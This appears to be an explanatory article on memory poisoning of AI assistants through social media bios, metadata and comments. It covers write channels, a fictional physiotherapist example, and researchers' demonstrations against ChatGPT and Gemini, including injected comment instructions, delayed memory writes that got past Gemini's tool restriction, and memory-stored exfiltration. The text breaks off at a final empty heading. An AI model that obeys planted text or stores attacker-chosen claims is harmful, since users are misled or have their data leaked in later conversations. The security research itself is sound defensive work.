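# Memory poisoning of AI assistants through social media profiles and comments

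## How assistants remember, and how they come to read social media

Memory poisoning is an attack in which an outsider causes an AI assistant to store a false fact, preference or instruction, which can then shape its later answers. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to other text. A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works only from its context, which consists of the company's standing instructions, the user's messages, and any page or file the software has fetched. To let assistants learn about their users over time, companies have added long-term memory, which is text that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. These assistants also read public web pages, and on social media much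 of that text comes from strangers. Memory poisoning through a profile or a comment requires an assistant that both reads such pages and has long-term memory.

### What the assistants keep

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes called saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The assistant wrote them only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip. OpenAI moved on from this design because the notes went stale and ChatGPT forgot whatever it had not written down, according to *Dreaming*, the company's announcement of its 2026 memory system. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes over a user's chat history and composes memories from many conversations. The 2026 system builds on that process. It revises old entries as time passes, so a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes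 one about a past trip, and it picks up details that the user never asked it to keep.

Those memories can draw on more than the user's own words. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps as possible sources, depending on plan and region. The connected apps include Gmail, and a mailbox holds mostly text that other people wrote.

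Anthropic has gone in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory, still used on Enterprise plans, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The current version saves separate topics during the conversation, either at the user's request or unprompted, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude also shares one memory between ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer delegated tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud, so something that comes up during a task can surface in a later, unrelated chat.

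Microsoft 365 Copilot stores saved memories, details inferred from chat history, and custom instructions in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. It also merges related memories and updates outdated ones, so an entry may no longer match any single message. Microsoft (2025) scheduled the chat-history feature for general availability in mid-September 2026.

Gemini keeps facts that the user types in or asks it to remember, such as not owning a car (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). A newer feature, Personal Intelligence, also lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube history. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) acknowledges the feature's faults, including that the model mistakes other people's preferences for the user's. For example, it may find a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user likes heavy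 metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. This example involves no attacker, but it suggests that these systems can lose track of whom a text is about, and comment threads are full of other people's preferences.

Agents are assistants that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. They often keep notes in plain text files. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, does this and loads some of its files when a new session starts. When a long task outgrows the model's context, many agents replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may also be saved in the files.

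### How text enters memory and comes back

The memory writer is the part of the system that selects what to store. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In a tool-based system, the model that talks to the user also issues the command to save something. In an external-manager system, a separate model processes the conversation and selects what to store. Mem0, a memory component that developers can attach to their own assistants, uses the external-manager design.

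Two equations describe both designs. Let U = (q, d) be what the user brings to a conversation, where q is the request and d is any document or page that comes with it. If M is the existing store of memories and W is the memory writer, the store afterwards is

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

and the answer y to a later request U′ is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where R retrieves memories and G is the model that generates the answer. The trouble starts in the first equation. W works on the whole of U, so a stranger's page d sits beside the user's own request q when the system picks what to keep. In the second equation d has gone, and the only trace of it is whatever W put into the store.

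Pulipaka and colleagues class ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as tool-based. The label now only partly fits ChatGPT, because dreaming reviews old chats in the background, much as an external manager would. The difference affects when anyone can catch a mistake. A model that saves during the chat can alert the user immediately, as Copilot does with a "Memory updated" notice. Mem0 consolidates memories asynchronously, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the system has already taken in the hostile text by the time consolidation runs.

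Assistants bring stored memories into a conversation in one of three ways. The simplest is to include all of them in the context of every conversation. ChatGPT's saved memories appear to have worked this way in 2024. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security blog post, reports that they were listed at the end of the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Claude's older daily summary also goes into every new chat outside a project.

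Search by similarity is more selective. The software turns each memory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the new question, then fetches the memories whose embeddings are closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which is near 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Mem0 retrieves memories by similarity, and Venkatachary names dense retrieval, another term for search with embeddings, as part of Gemini's system. Gemini has to select because its underlying model, Gemini 3, can take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, and a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude.

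Alternatively, a second language model can read the stored entries, or short descriptions of them, and pass on the ones that look useful. Vendors' public descriptions often don't specify the method. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when doing so is likely to improve a response, and Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes Gemini making a similar judgement for each prompt.

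How an assistant retrieves memories determines which conversations a planted memory can affect. If the system loads every memory, a false note about running shoes is present in every conversation. If it searches by similarity or has a second model choose, the note will probably appear when the user asks about shoes but not in a conversation about tax.

### Routes from social platforms to assistants

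Web search is the most ordinary way for an assistant to come to read social media, and the user may not know that a social page is among the results. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it grounds some Gemini responses in Search results. Gemini can also use public information from Search and YouTube even when the user has disconnected those apps from Personal Intelligence. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot search the web too. OpenAI lets ChatGPT use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to word a search query, so a false memory could influence which pages the assistant reads next.

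A user can also give an assistant a link to a profile or thread and ask for a summary, or ask Gemini in the Chrome browser about the page on screen. Many platforms show only part of a profile to visitors without an account, so an assistant that fetches the link from outside the user's browser may get little more than a title and a description.

A browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf, can get past that limit. In a logged-in session, it can read whatever the user can, including private messages and posts restricted to friends. Google says Gemini collects screen captures and remote-browser cookies containing website logins, and it tells users to supervise Gemini's browsing closely. OpenAI and Anthropic both released browser agents in 2025.

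Connectors link an assistant to another service so that it can fetch data without opening a page. Gemini accepts third-party connectors, including those built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links. Google warns that it does not monitor or secure data from custom connectors. A connector to a mailbox may matter as much as one to a social platform, because platforms commonly email users when somebody comments, and some of those emails quote the comment. If a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, a stranger's comment could in principle reach the assistant without any visit to the platform. This is an inference from how connectors and notification emails work, and OpenAI describes no such case.

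Some platforms have a built-in assistant, so the assistant is already where strangers post. Users of X can tag Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to ask about a post, and Meta has put Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Who writes the text on a social page

An attacker's options depend on which pieces of text they can write, and visitors do not see all of those pieces equally well.

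| Text | Who writes it | What a human visitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Display name, job title, bio | The account holder | Normally all of it |
| Image description | The account holder, or the platform's software | Usually nothing, unless the visitor uses a screen reader |
| Link preview | The owner of the linked page; the account holder chooses the link | A title, a picture and a short extract |
| Comment or reply | Anyone whom the platform and the account holder allow | Normally all of it, though platforms fold long threads |

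An attacker who controls only a profile has to wait for an assistant to read it or lure a user there, but a commenter can post on a page that already has many readers, such as that of a well-known company or a popular video. A person can see where the page owner's text ends and the comments begin, but a model often receives the page as one run of text, with the boundaries marked only if the software that fetched it kept them.

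Microsoft's security researchers found businesses trying to get assistants to remember them as trusted sources. They noted that many of the same websites host comment sections and forums, and warned that an assistant that remembers a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers write there. They report no case of this.

### Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning

A language model receives both instructions and information as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in outside content, such as a web page, so that the model follows them as if its user had written them. This is called indirect prompt injection, or cross-prompt injection in Microsoft's terminology. The attacker never talks to the assistant and only has to leave the text where the assistant will read it.

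Memory poisoning occurs when text gets an assistant to save something the attacker chose. The text doesn't always need to include an instruction, because a memory writer may also store a plain false statement. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists memory poisoning as technique AML.T0080. Microsoft describes three ways to poison an assistant's memory: a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, hidden instructions in a document, email or web page, and a trick that persuades the user to paste a prompt. Text planted in a bio or comment most resembles the hidden instructions, but the cases Microsoft collected involved links.

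Pulipaka and colleagues model an attacker who controls only some outside content. The attacker cannot see the user's memories or write to them directly, and is absent from the later conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a marketing page causes the assistant to store a memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. A more serious example is a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address.

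A memory poisoning attack has to succeed at three stages. The storage rate is the share of trials in which the planted claim reaches memory. The retrieval rate is the share of stored planted memories that come back in a later conversation, and the use rate is the share of retrievals that change what the assistant says or does. The overall success rate is the product of the three. If each were one half, the attack would succeed one time in eight, so a high storage rate alone does not establish a high risk.

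An ordinary injection affects only the conversation in which the assistant reads the planted text. A poisoned memory can affect many later conversations, long after the commenter has deleted the comment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all keep saved memories when the user deletes the chat that produced them, so deleting that chat does not remove the poisoned memory.

Memory poisoning also differs from tampering with training data, in which an attacker gets text into the material a company uses to train a model and so changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This may affect everyone who uses the model, and no user can undo it by deleting an entry. Memory poisoning does not change the weights and normally affects one user's account, where the user can delete the entry if they find it. A single public comment could in theory be used for both attacks, since Google,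 for example, uses publicly accessible information to develop its machine-learning technologies. But in training, the comment is mixed with an enormous amount of other text, while a memory writer may process only one page and one conversation.

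## How a bio, a metadata field or a comment can become a stored memory

Someone who edits a profile or leaves a comment has no access to an assistant's memory, so their text ends up there only if the assistant saves it during ordinary work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this can happen, which it calls write channels, and nine weaknesses that leave the channels open. The paper assumes an attacker who cannot see or edit the memory, does not know which model the agent uses and cannot pose as the user. Its analysis covers web pages, emails, documents and tool output, but not profiles or comment threads specifically, so applying it to them is an inference.

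### Four write channels

In the simplest channel, a page contains an explicit instruction to remember something, and the agent stores exactly what the instruction specifies. Dash and colleagues call this a direct write. In the other channels, the model itself determines what to store.

Many agents have a standing policy on what to save. OpenClaw's instructions, for example, tell it to keep relevant or important information. The agent may then save information from any page it reads during a task, even if nobody asked it to. Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, can also preserve claims from those pages. After a task with an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user, some agents write up the steps as a skill, which is a set of instructions for next time. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, does this, but OpenClaw does not.

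Dash and colleagues sort planted text into six classes by the weakness it exploits. The table lists each class with the write channel it uses.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Planted text that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command in the text | The command | An order to remember something; an order that takes effect once the user says something like "yes" |
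| Standing policy | Any content that comes up in a task | The model's reading of the policy | A false statement presented as ordinary fact; an invented record of a past task |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | One claim repeated in several places |
| Experience to procedure | A task whose steps look reusable | The model's judgement | A harmful step inside an otherwise sensible task |

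The two kinds of order are strong-signal text because they contain recognisable commands. The false statement, the invented record and the harmful step are weak-signal text, which filters built for prompt injection catch less often. Repetition is harder to classify. Dash and colleagues count it as strong-signal, but in some of their test cases each repeat blends into the surrounding prose, and a filter that looks for commands would find none there.

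### Why the channels are open

For social media, the most important weakness is probably the loss of source attribution. An agent puts the user's messages, fetched pages, tool outputs and older memories into one context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish their sources. A claim in a stranger's bio may then influence the model as much as something the user typed. Dash and colleagues take this point from earlier work on how models cite retrieved documents and do not measure it separately.

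Models take a claim's source into account when it is clearly labelled. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each with a named source. The models generally favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Each label was right beside its claim. When software reduces a web page to plain text, the label may be missing or far from the claim, so attribution is more likely to fail.

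Agents also typically don't check a memory between deciding to save it and saving it. A check would help with crude cases, but some harmful memories look innocent on their own. *MemPoison* (2026) describes plausible fragments that do damage only when the agent retrieves them together, and concludes that judging each entry in isolation is inadequate. For example, an agent might store one note that a certain page is the official list of local physiotherapists and another that the page names somebody as the knee specialist. A reviewer who saw only one of these notes would have little reason to object.

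The remaining weaknesses make particular channels easier to exploit. Models confuse instructions with information, which opens the explicit channel. Save policies are vague, so a false statement can satisfy them if it seems relevant. Compaction prompts usually don't include an instruction to separate trusted from untrusted text. Outside text also counts towards the limit that triggers compaction, so someone who writes a long page can partly influence when compaction happens. Agents that write skills don't inspect them. Hermes also refines its skills with use and treats each run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step can become more entrenched.

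### Bios, metadata and threads

A bio suits the standing policy because it is short, consists mostly of factual statements about a named person, and is relevant whenever the user has asked about that person. A false statement in a bio needs no command to get attention and does not look out of place among true ones. This is an inference from Dash and colleagues' tests on documents and emails that contained a single authoritative falsehood. Their two agents differed greatly in how often they stored such statements, mainly because one saved things much more freely. The same bio could therefore work against one assistant but not another.

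The software that fetches a page converts it to text before the model reads it, and may place metadata such as a link preview or image description next to the visible bio with nothing to separate them. A page's description field exists to summarise the page, so a model could easily mistake planted text there for a fair summary. This too is inference, but attackers and researchers have both used these fields. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested eight carriers for planted instructions in web summarising, including description tags and image descriptions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 221 planted instructions in the metadata tags of public web pages. Many were in the OpenGraph fields that social and messaging platforms use to build link previews, so text written on one site can appear on another.

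These instructions came from websites in general, and they made up only about 3% of the instructions found in page bodies. The count doesn't show whether a memory writer would save such text. Dash and colleagues' benchmark doesn't show this either, because it skips the extraction step by giving the agent web content as a ready-made block labelled as external data.

One person can easily repeat a claim in a comment thread by using five accounts and wording it differently in each. According to Dash and colleagues, compaction treats repetition as a sign of importance, so a repeated claim is more likely to survive into the summary. Their test cases repeat a claim at least three times within the supplied text, but the repeats do not come from separate commenters.

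Some evidence from outside memory research suggests that separate commenters would matter. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words in support of an answer, either as one record or divided into four. Dividing the text raised the models' support for that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. A comment thread is already divided this way, since each comment is a separate record.

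An assistant that treated a whole thread as one voice would make a different error, discounting real agreement among strangers. When Liu and colleagues merged four records from distinct sources into one, support fell by 9 to 32 points. In a further test with fictional products, the effect of dividing records varied between models and sometimes reversed.

Models also differ in how they react to repetition alone. In the simulated social media of *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements about 1.0 point higher for truth and 1.2 points higher for importance than statements it had not seen. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change in either rating. The importance rating seems more relevant to compaction, which has to select what to keep. But none of these three experiments involved writing to memory, so it remains uncertain whether a real thread would have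 this effect, and it may well depend on the model.

### Three conditions for success

A stored claim does nothing until the assistant retrieves and uses it. In the notation of Pulipaka and colleagues, U is a request q together with a page d, W is the memory writer, R retrieves memories from the store M, and G generates the answer y. A prime marks the later request and the updated store. If m is the claim an attacker wants stored, the attack succeeds only if all three of these conditions hold:

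1. Written: m ∈ W(U, M), so the memory writer stores the claim.
2. Retrieved: m ∈ R(U′, M′), so the claim comes back in the later conversation.
3. Used: y follows m, so the answer serves the attacker's aim instead of the user's.

Memory writers reword what they store, so Pulipaka and colleagues count a match when the stored text has the same meaning as m, although the notation implies an exact match. The equation for the updated store, M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), also suggests that memory only grows, but ChatGPT and Copilot revise old entries too, so a planted claim could in principle end up inside an entry that started out true. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists forums and product reviews among the possible carriers and notes that an attempt can fail at any of the three stages, partly because the text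 is reworded.

Dash and colleagues split the first condition in two, because the attacker has to cause a write and also control what it contains, and they combine retrieval with use. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. The three conditions don't cover sharing and forgetting, which affect how far a false memory spreads and whether anyone can remove it. The survey also cites work in which a prominent retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions, so a clear request from the user may not be enough to stop an attack at the third condition.

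### False memories about the user and about other people

Pulipaka and colleagues study false memories about the user, such as a preference for brand X. Dash and colleagues also include false memories about anything else, which they call world facts. If an assistant wrongly records that the user prefers brand X, it may describe every brand accurately and still recommend the wrong one. If it wrongly records that brand X won a safety award, its information about the brand is false even though its record of the user's preferences is correct.

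Profiles are better suited to claims about third parties. A bio normally describes its owner to any visitor, so a sentence about the reader's preferences would look odd there. But ChatGPT and Claude store memories mainly to record facts about their users. Their memory writers might skip a fact about a stranger, or turn it into a fact about the user, such as an interest in this person's services. The claims that are easiest to plant in a profile may therefore be among the harder ones to get into a consumer assistant's memory. Neither paper tests this on social media text.

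An assistant that remembers "This account is a reliable source" has stored a judgement about whether to trust a third party. This can do more harm than storing a single wrong fact, such as a clinic's opening hours, which a phone call will correct. If the assistant stores that an account is reliable on knee injuries, it may give extra weight to anything the account posts, including future posts. The account could offer sound advice when the assistant saves the judgement and start promoting a product months later. Microsoft caught businesses seeking this kind of judgement by trying to get assistants to remember them as trusted sources.

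Such a memory changes nothing unless the assistant comes across the account again. Dash and colleagues list "trust hijacking" among the six attacker goals in their data, but they report results by class of planted text rather than by goal, so they give no separate success rate for it. An effect is plausible, because Schuster and colleagues found that when two sources of the same type disagreed, models tended to side with the one that had more followers or a larger circulation. But those details were in the prompt, and they did not test a note on reliability that came from memory.

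### A worked example

Suppose a user looking for a physiotherapist gives an assistant five profiles and asks for a shortlist of three. One profile belongs to Helen Tarrant, a fictional physiotherapist. Her bio correctly lists her clinic's address and opening hours, but falsely claims that the city's running clubs refer runners with knee injuries to her. The bio contains no commands.

Here q is the request for a shortlist and d is the text of the five profiles. The assistant puts Tarrant on the list and attributes the claim to her profile, so the user can discount it. It also saves a note about her, under its standing policy of saving useful information. Three weeks later, the user asks what to do about a knee that has been sore since Sunday's run. The table traces the claim from the bio to that second conversation.

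| Stage | Form of the claim | Is it still marked as her own claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile page | A sentence in her bio | Yes, by its position on the page |
| Text that reaches the model | The same sentence among text from five profiles | Only if the software kept the field names |
| First answer | "According to her profile, running clubs send her their knee injuries" | Yes, in words |
| Stored memory | "Helen Tarrant treats the running clubs' knee injuries" | No |
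| Answer three weeks later | Advice to see Tarrant, because the running clubs use her | No |

The label can be lost when the software extracts the text, but in this example the memory writer removes it. The phrase "according to her profile" adds nothing to the claim itself, so a writer that has to be brief will tend to drop it. The rest of the system then works as designed. The new question U′ and m both concern a knee, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories came back far more often on related questions than on unrelated ones. When G composes the answer y, the profile is no longer in the context, and nothing in the note suggests that it needs checking.

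The attack could have failed at each stage. The assistant might have saved only the names on the shortlist, failed to retrieve the note when the user mentioned the knee, or searched the web again and found no mention of the running clubs. But saving only the names would not have removed all the harm, because the false claim may have put Tarrant on the shortlist, and an accurate memory that the user shortlisted her would preserve that advantage.

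Several experiments suggest that losing the label is common. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) coined the term "factwashing" for rewrites that keep a claim but drop who made it, how sure they were or when it held. Kwon's automatic checker flagged this problem in 5 of 8 memories that unmodified Mem0 made from hedged hearsay. The sample is tiny, and about one in four of the checker's flags on real output is a false alarm. In a larger set that Kwon labelled by hand, factwashing accounted for 55% of the bad memories from conversational hearsay and 7% of those from business email. Tarrant's sentence may be more vulnerable than hearsay because it has no "apparently" or "someone said" to preserve, and only its position in a bio showed whose claim it was.

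Naming a memory's source may not be enough to protect the user. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested agents that decide on access requests using a stored note, which falsely said that an employee was an administrator. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, had rewritten all ten hedged remarks they were given as flat statements of this kind, while a store that kept the original wording rewrote none. Adding "a user states" to the note made little or no difference to four of the five models, which granted unauthorised access in about 80% of cases either way. Changing the note to say she was "probably" an administrator reduced the rate to between 0% and 40%. A memory that begins "Tarrant's profile states" might therefore influence the later answer almost as much as one with no source. However, the result comes from a small set of constructed scenarios, and access control differs from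 choosing a physiotherapist.

A better memory would store any qualification of a claim in its own field. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared notes that had labelled lines for claim, source, certainty and date with notes that put the same qualification in brackets. When the notes were compressed tightly enough to force losses, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the qualification in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% and 41%. Labels helped both models by about 15 points, but even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification or the whole claim most of the time.

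Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further and store the original text separately from the claims a model draws from it. Each claim must link to the passage that supports it. On BEAM-100K, a test of questions about very long conversations, their system averaged 48.3, against 40.7 for the best alternative. The test included no attackers. In Tarrant's case, the link would lead to her own bio, which shows only that she made the claim. A later reader could still check that source, whereas a memory without one can be judged only on its wording, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out.

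### The cost of ignoring bios

An assistant could avoid the problem by never storing anything from a bio, but it would be less useful. A user who asks for a shortlist probably wants the assistant to remember who was on it and why. A bio is also a legitimate source for what people say about themselves, and it may be the best source for some details, such as the name they go by or the languages they speak.

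Tarrant's authority depends on the subject. She knows her own opening hours and has little reason to misstate them. She also knows whether she holds a professional qualification, but an impostor would also claim to have one, so an assistant should look for a public register. The running clubs are a better source than she is on whom they recommend, and she has an obvious interest in the answer. Her bio could make all three claims in one sentence. To treat each claim appropriately, a memory writer needs a record of who is speaking, which it is liable to lose.

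Distrusting memory in general also has drawbacks. When Kwon told the access-control agents that their stored note was unreliable and must not be trusted, they stopped granting unauthorised access, but they also referred every request elsewhere, even when the note was correct. In a further test, three models that could consult a reliable staff directory made the right decision every time. An assistant could similarly check Tarrant's qualification in a professional register. Her claim about the running clubs is harder to check, because nobody keeps a register of whom they recommend.

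## Demonstrations by security researchers on deployed assistants

Security researchers have planted false memories in several commercial assistants, mostly through documents and web pages they wrote themselves. The work closest to social media, by the security company Tenable, used comments on a blog. Tenable began reporting weaknesses in ChatGPT to OpenAI in December 2024 and described seven of them in *HackedGPT* in November 2025.

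### A blog comment and ChatGPT's memory

When a user gave ChatGPT a link, the main model passed it to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. SearchGPT read the page and returned a written answer, without access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. In Tenable's example, an account's memory asked for emojis in every reply, but SearchGPT's reply had none. The separation is presumably meant to limit the damage a hostile page can do, since SearchGPT cannot leak user information it has no access to.

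The researchers set up blogs with dummy content, left instructions for SearchGPT in the comments and asked ChatGPT for a summary. SearchGPT followed the instructions. Such a comment could harm the user directly, for example by making SearchGPT add a phishing link to the end of an otherwise normal summary. But SearchGPT's answer also became part of the conversation, which the main model reads before each reply. If the comment made SearchGPT include instructions in its answer, the main model could follow them without identifying their source. The main model can also write memories, so these instructions could cause it to store one.

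The separation kept SearchGPT from reading memories, but text could still pass from the page to the model that writes them. In the notation used earlier, the main model receives SearchGPT's account of the page, s, instead of the page itself, d, so the memory writer W works on (q, s). This protects memory only if s leaves out whatever the attacker put in d. A good summary need not repeat a command, so a more robust browsing model should help against strong-signal text. It would help less against a plain false statement, because a faithful summary of a comment thread includes what the commenters claim. This last point is an inference, because Tenable's demonstrations all used commands.

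Tenable's advisory on the memory weakness, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists news sites and blogs with comment sections as places to plant text. Tenable explains that SearchGPT can pass instructions to ChatGPT, and concludes that an attacker could use comments on popular sites to compromise the memories of anyone who asks for a summary. Neither the advisory nor *HackedGPT* reports a demonstration of this full attack. *HackedGPT* describes two demonstrations that begin with a comment and a separate one that ends in a memory. The table compares the more elaborate comment demonstration with the memory one.

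| Step | Comment demonstration | Memory demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the planted text | A comment on a blog post | Tenable does not specify it |
| Main model follows instructions relayed by SearchGPT | Yes | Yes, in Tenable's description of the technique |
| Main model saves a memory | No | Yes |
| Later conversations change | No | Yes, each reply leaks private data |
| Version shown | ChatGPT 5 | ChatGPT 4o |

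Tenable thus combined steps that it had demonstrated separately. The Hacker News (2025), which received the report from the researchers Moshe Bernstein and Liv Matan, likewise describes the memory technique as instructions hidden in a website. Tenable did not publish a complete run from comment to memory, but one would probably have worked on some version of ChatGPT at the time, because both demonstrations depend on the same relay and nothing in Tenable's description suggests that SearchGPT treated comments differently from the rest of a page.

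Tenable also found a way to reach users who had not supplied a link. The researchers built a website on an obscure subject, waited for OpenAI's crawler to index it and asked ChatGPT a question about that subject. ChatGPT found the site and followed the text planted there. This method is less suited to social media. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a site that served the planted text only to OpenAI's software and a harmless page to everybody else, which a commenter cannot do on somebody else's platform. ChatGPT also opened a page only when the short extracts in search results were not enough to answer the question, so a comment far down a thread might never reach the model.

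### What OpenAI fixed after Tenable's reports

Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on the memory weakness on 30 December 2024, and OpenAI added another person to the exchange on 3 January. Tenable then asked for an update six times up to 16 March 2025. Its advisory lists no reply to these requests and no solution. In November, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the weaknesses and that several still worked in ChatGPT 5. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* gives the same account. Neither account specifies whether OpenAI had fixed the memory weakness.

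The best-documented fix concerns links that contain a prompt. ChatGPT used to submit the prompt automatically when a user clicked the link, and the prompt could include an instruction to save a memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI rolled out a fix to everyone by 30 April 2025, Tenable found on 6 May that the problem remained, and OpenAI reported new protections against automatic submission in July. These protections help with the kind of link that Microsoft found businesses using, but they don't protect against a comment that ChatGPT reads while summarising a page.

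OpenAI has also strengthened its check on web addresses, which is meant to stop ChatGPT from sending private data to an attacker's server. Tenable bypassed the check in 2024, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) listed the problem as unresolved. The newer version uses OpenAI's own web index. ChatGPT will open an address that OpenAI's crawler has already encountered but treats one it composes itself as unsafe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026) gives a mixed verdict, saying that attacks have become more complex but the problem is not solved.

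This kind of check limits what leaves ChatGPT but does not affect what enters its memory. It greatly hinders data theft but does little to stop an attacker who wants the assistant to recommend a clinic or trust an account, because the false recommendation reaches the user in an ordinary answer and needs no outgoing link.

It is unclear whether the comment route still works, because OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's memory system since Tenable's tests. The background process that now composes memories may be less likely to save text relayed from a web page, or it may save claims that the older system would have ignored.

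### Earlier false memories in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, reported planting false memories in ChatGPT in May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced the memory feature. Of the three routes he tried, a Google document and an uploaded image worked. ChatGPT stored each bullet point in the document as a separate memory, then used the stored memories in a new conversation. He also reported creating dozens of false memories in one attempt and finding a way to make ChatGPT delete every memory it had.

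Poisoning ChatGPT's memory through browsing was harder, because ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but refused to save anything from it. He eventually found two techniques that got past the refusal. One had worked at least two or three times when he wrote, and he described the other as flaky. These successes ruled out the firm rule he had suspected against saving memories after reading a web page, and he concluded that the protection probably depended on a language model's judgement.

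In 2024, ChatGPT often followed instructions on a web page to create an image but refused to save a memory from the same kind of page. A model that follows one instruction in a comment may therefore still refuse an instruction to save a memory, which has some bearing on the run that Tenable did not publish. The difference also matters for social media in general, because assistants normally read profiles and threads through browsing, the least reliable of Rehberger's three routes.

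OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that an outsider's text could alter a user's stored profile and, through it, every later conversation. He did not report a detailed explanation from OpenAI. One possible defence of the decision is that nobody had broken into an account and the model had only mishandled the text, but the user is left with a false memory either way.

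OpenAI reacted differently when Rehberger combined a false memory with data theft. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a website that made ChatGPT's Mac app store an instruction to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server. The instruction stayed active in new conversations. Rehberger reported this in June 2024, and in September OpenAI released a version of the app that blocked the leak, but websites and documents could still write memories. In a statement quoted by Fox News, OpenAI called prompt injection an area of ongoing research and promised to address new techniques in the model itself.

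Unlike Tenable's comment case, Rehberger's demonstration was complete. Text on a web page became a memory, which came back in later sessions and changed what the assistant did. But Rehberger controlled the whole page, whereas a commenter controls only a small part of it and has to compete with the article and other comments.

### A delayed write in Gemini

Google's Gemini generally would not use sensitive tools, including memory, while it was processing text from outside. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got past this rule in late 2024 with a document that delayed the write to memory. Gemini summarised the document normally, but the summary also contained a condition for saving to memory that the user's next ordinary reply would meet. After that reply, Gemini treated the request to save as the user's own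 and stored several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. The false age was still in memory when Rehberger later asked Gemini about it.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low but did not rule out a fix. The low likelihood rating is defensible, because the user had to share a hostile document, continue the chat and overlook a notice that Gemini had saved something. Users might more readily share a hostile comment thread, since they have their own reasons to ask about a thread and don't have to accept a file from a stranger. The low impact rating is harder to defend because, as Rehberger pointed out, misinformation in memory could influence a person's later decisions even if few people were affected.

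Google responded more extensively to a broader set of attacks. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The attacks fell into five classes, one of which was memory poisoning. Like a comment, an invitation lets a stranger put text in front of the user's assistant without owning any page that the user visits. However, the sender needs the user's email address and has to target one person at a time.

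The team reported its findings in February 2025. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injected prompts. A confirmation step would help against a delayed write if it covered memory and showed the user exactly what Gemini was about to save. Google's summary of its changes does not mention memory, and Google tested the changes internally, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection they gave.

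### A web page in a session summary

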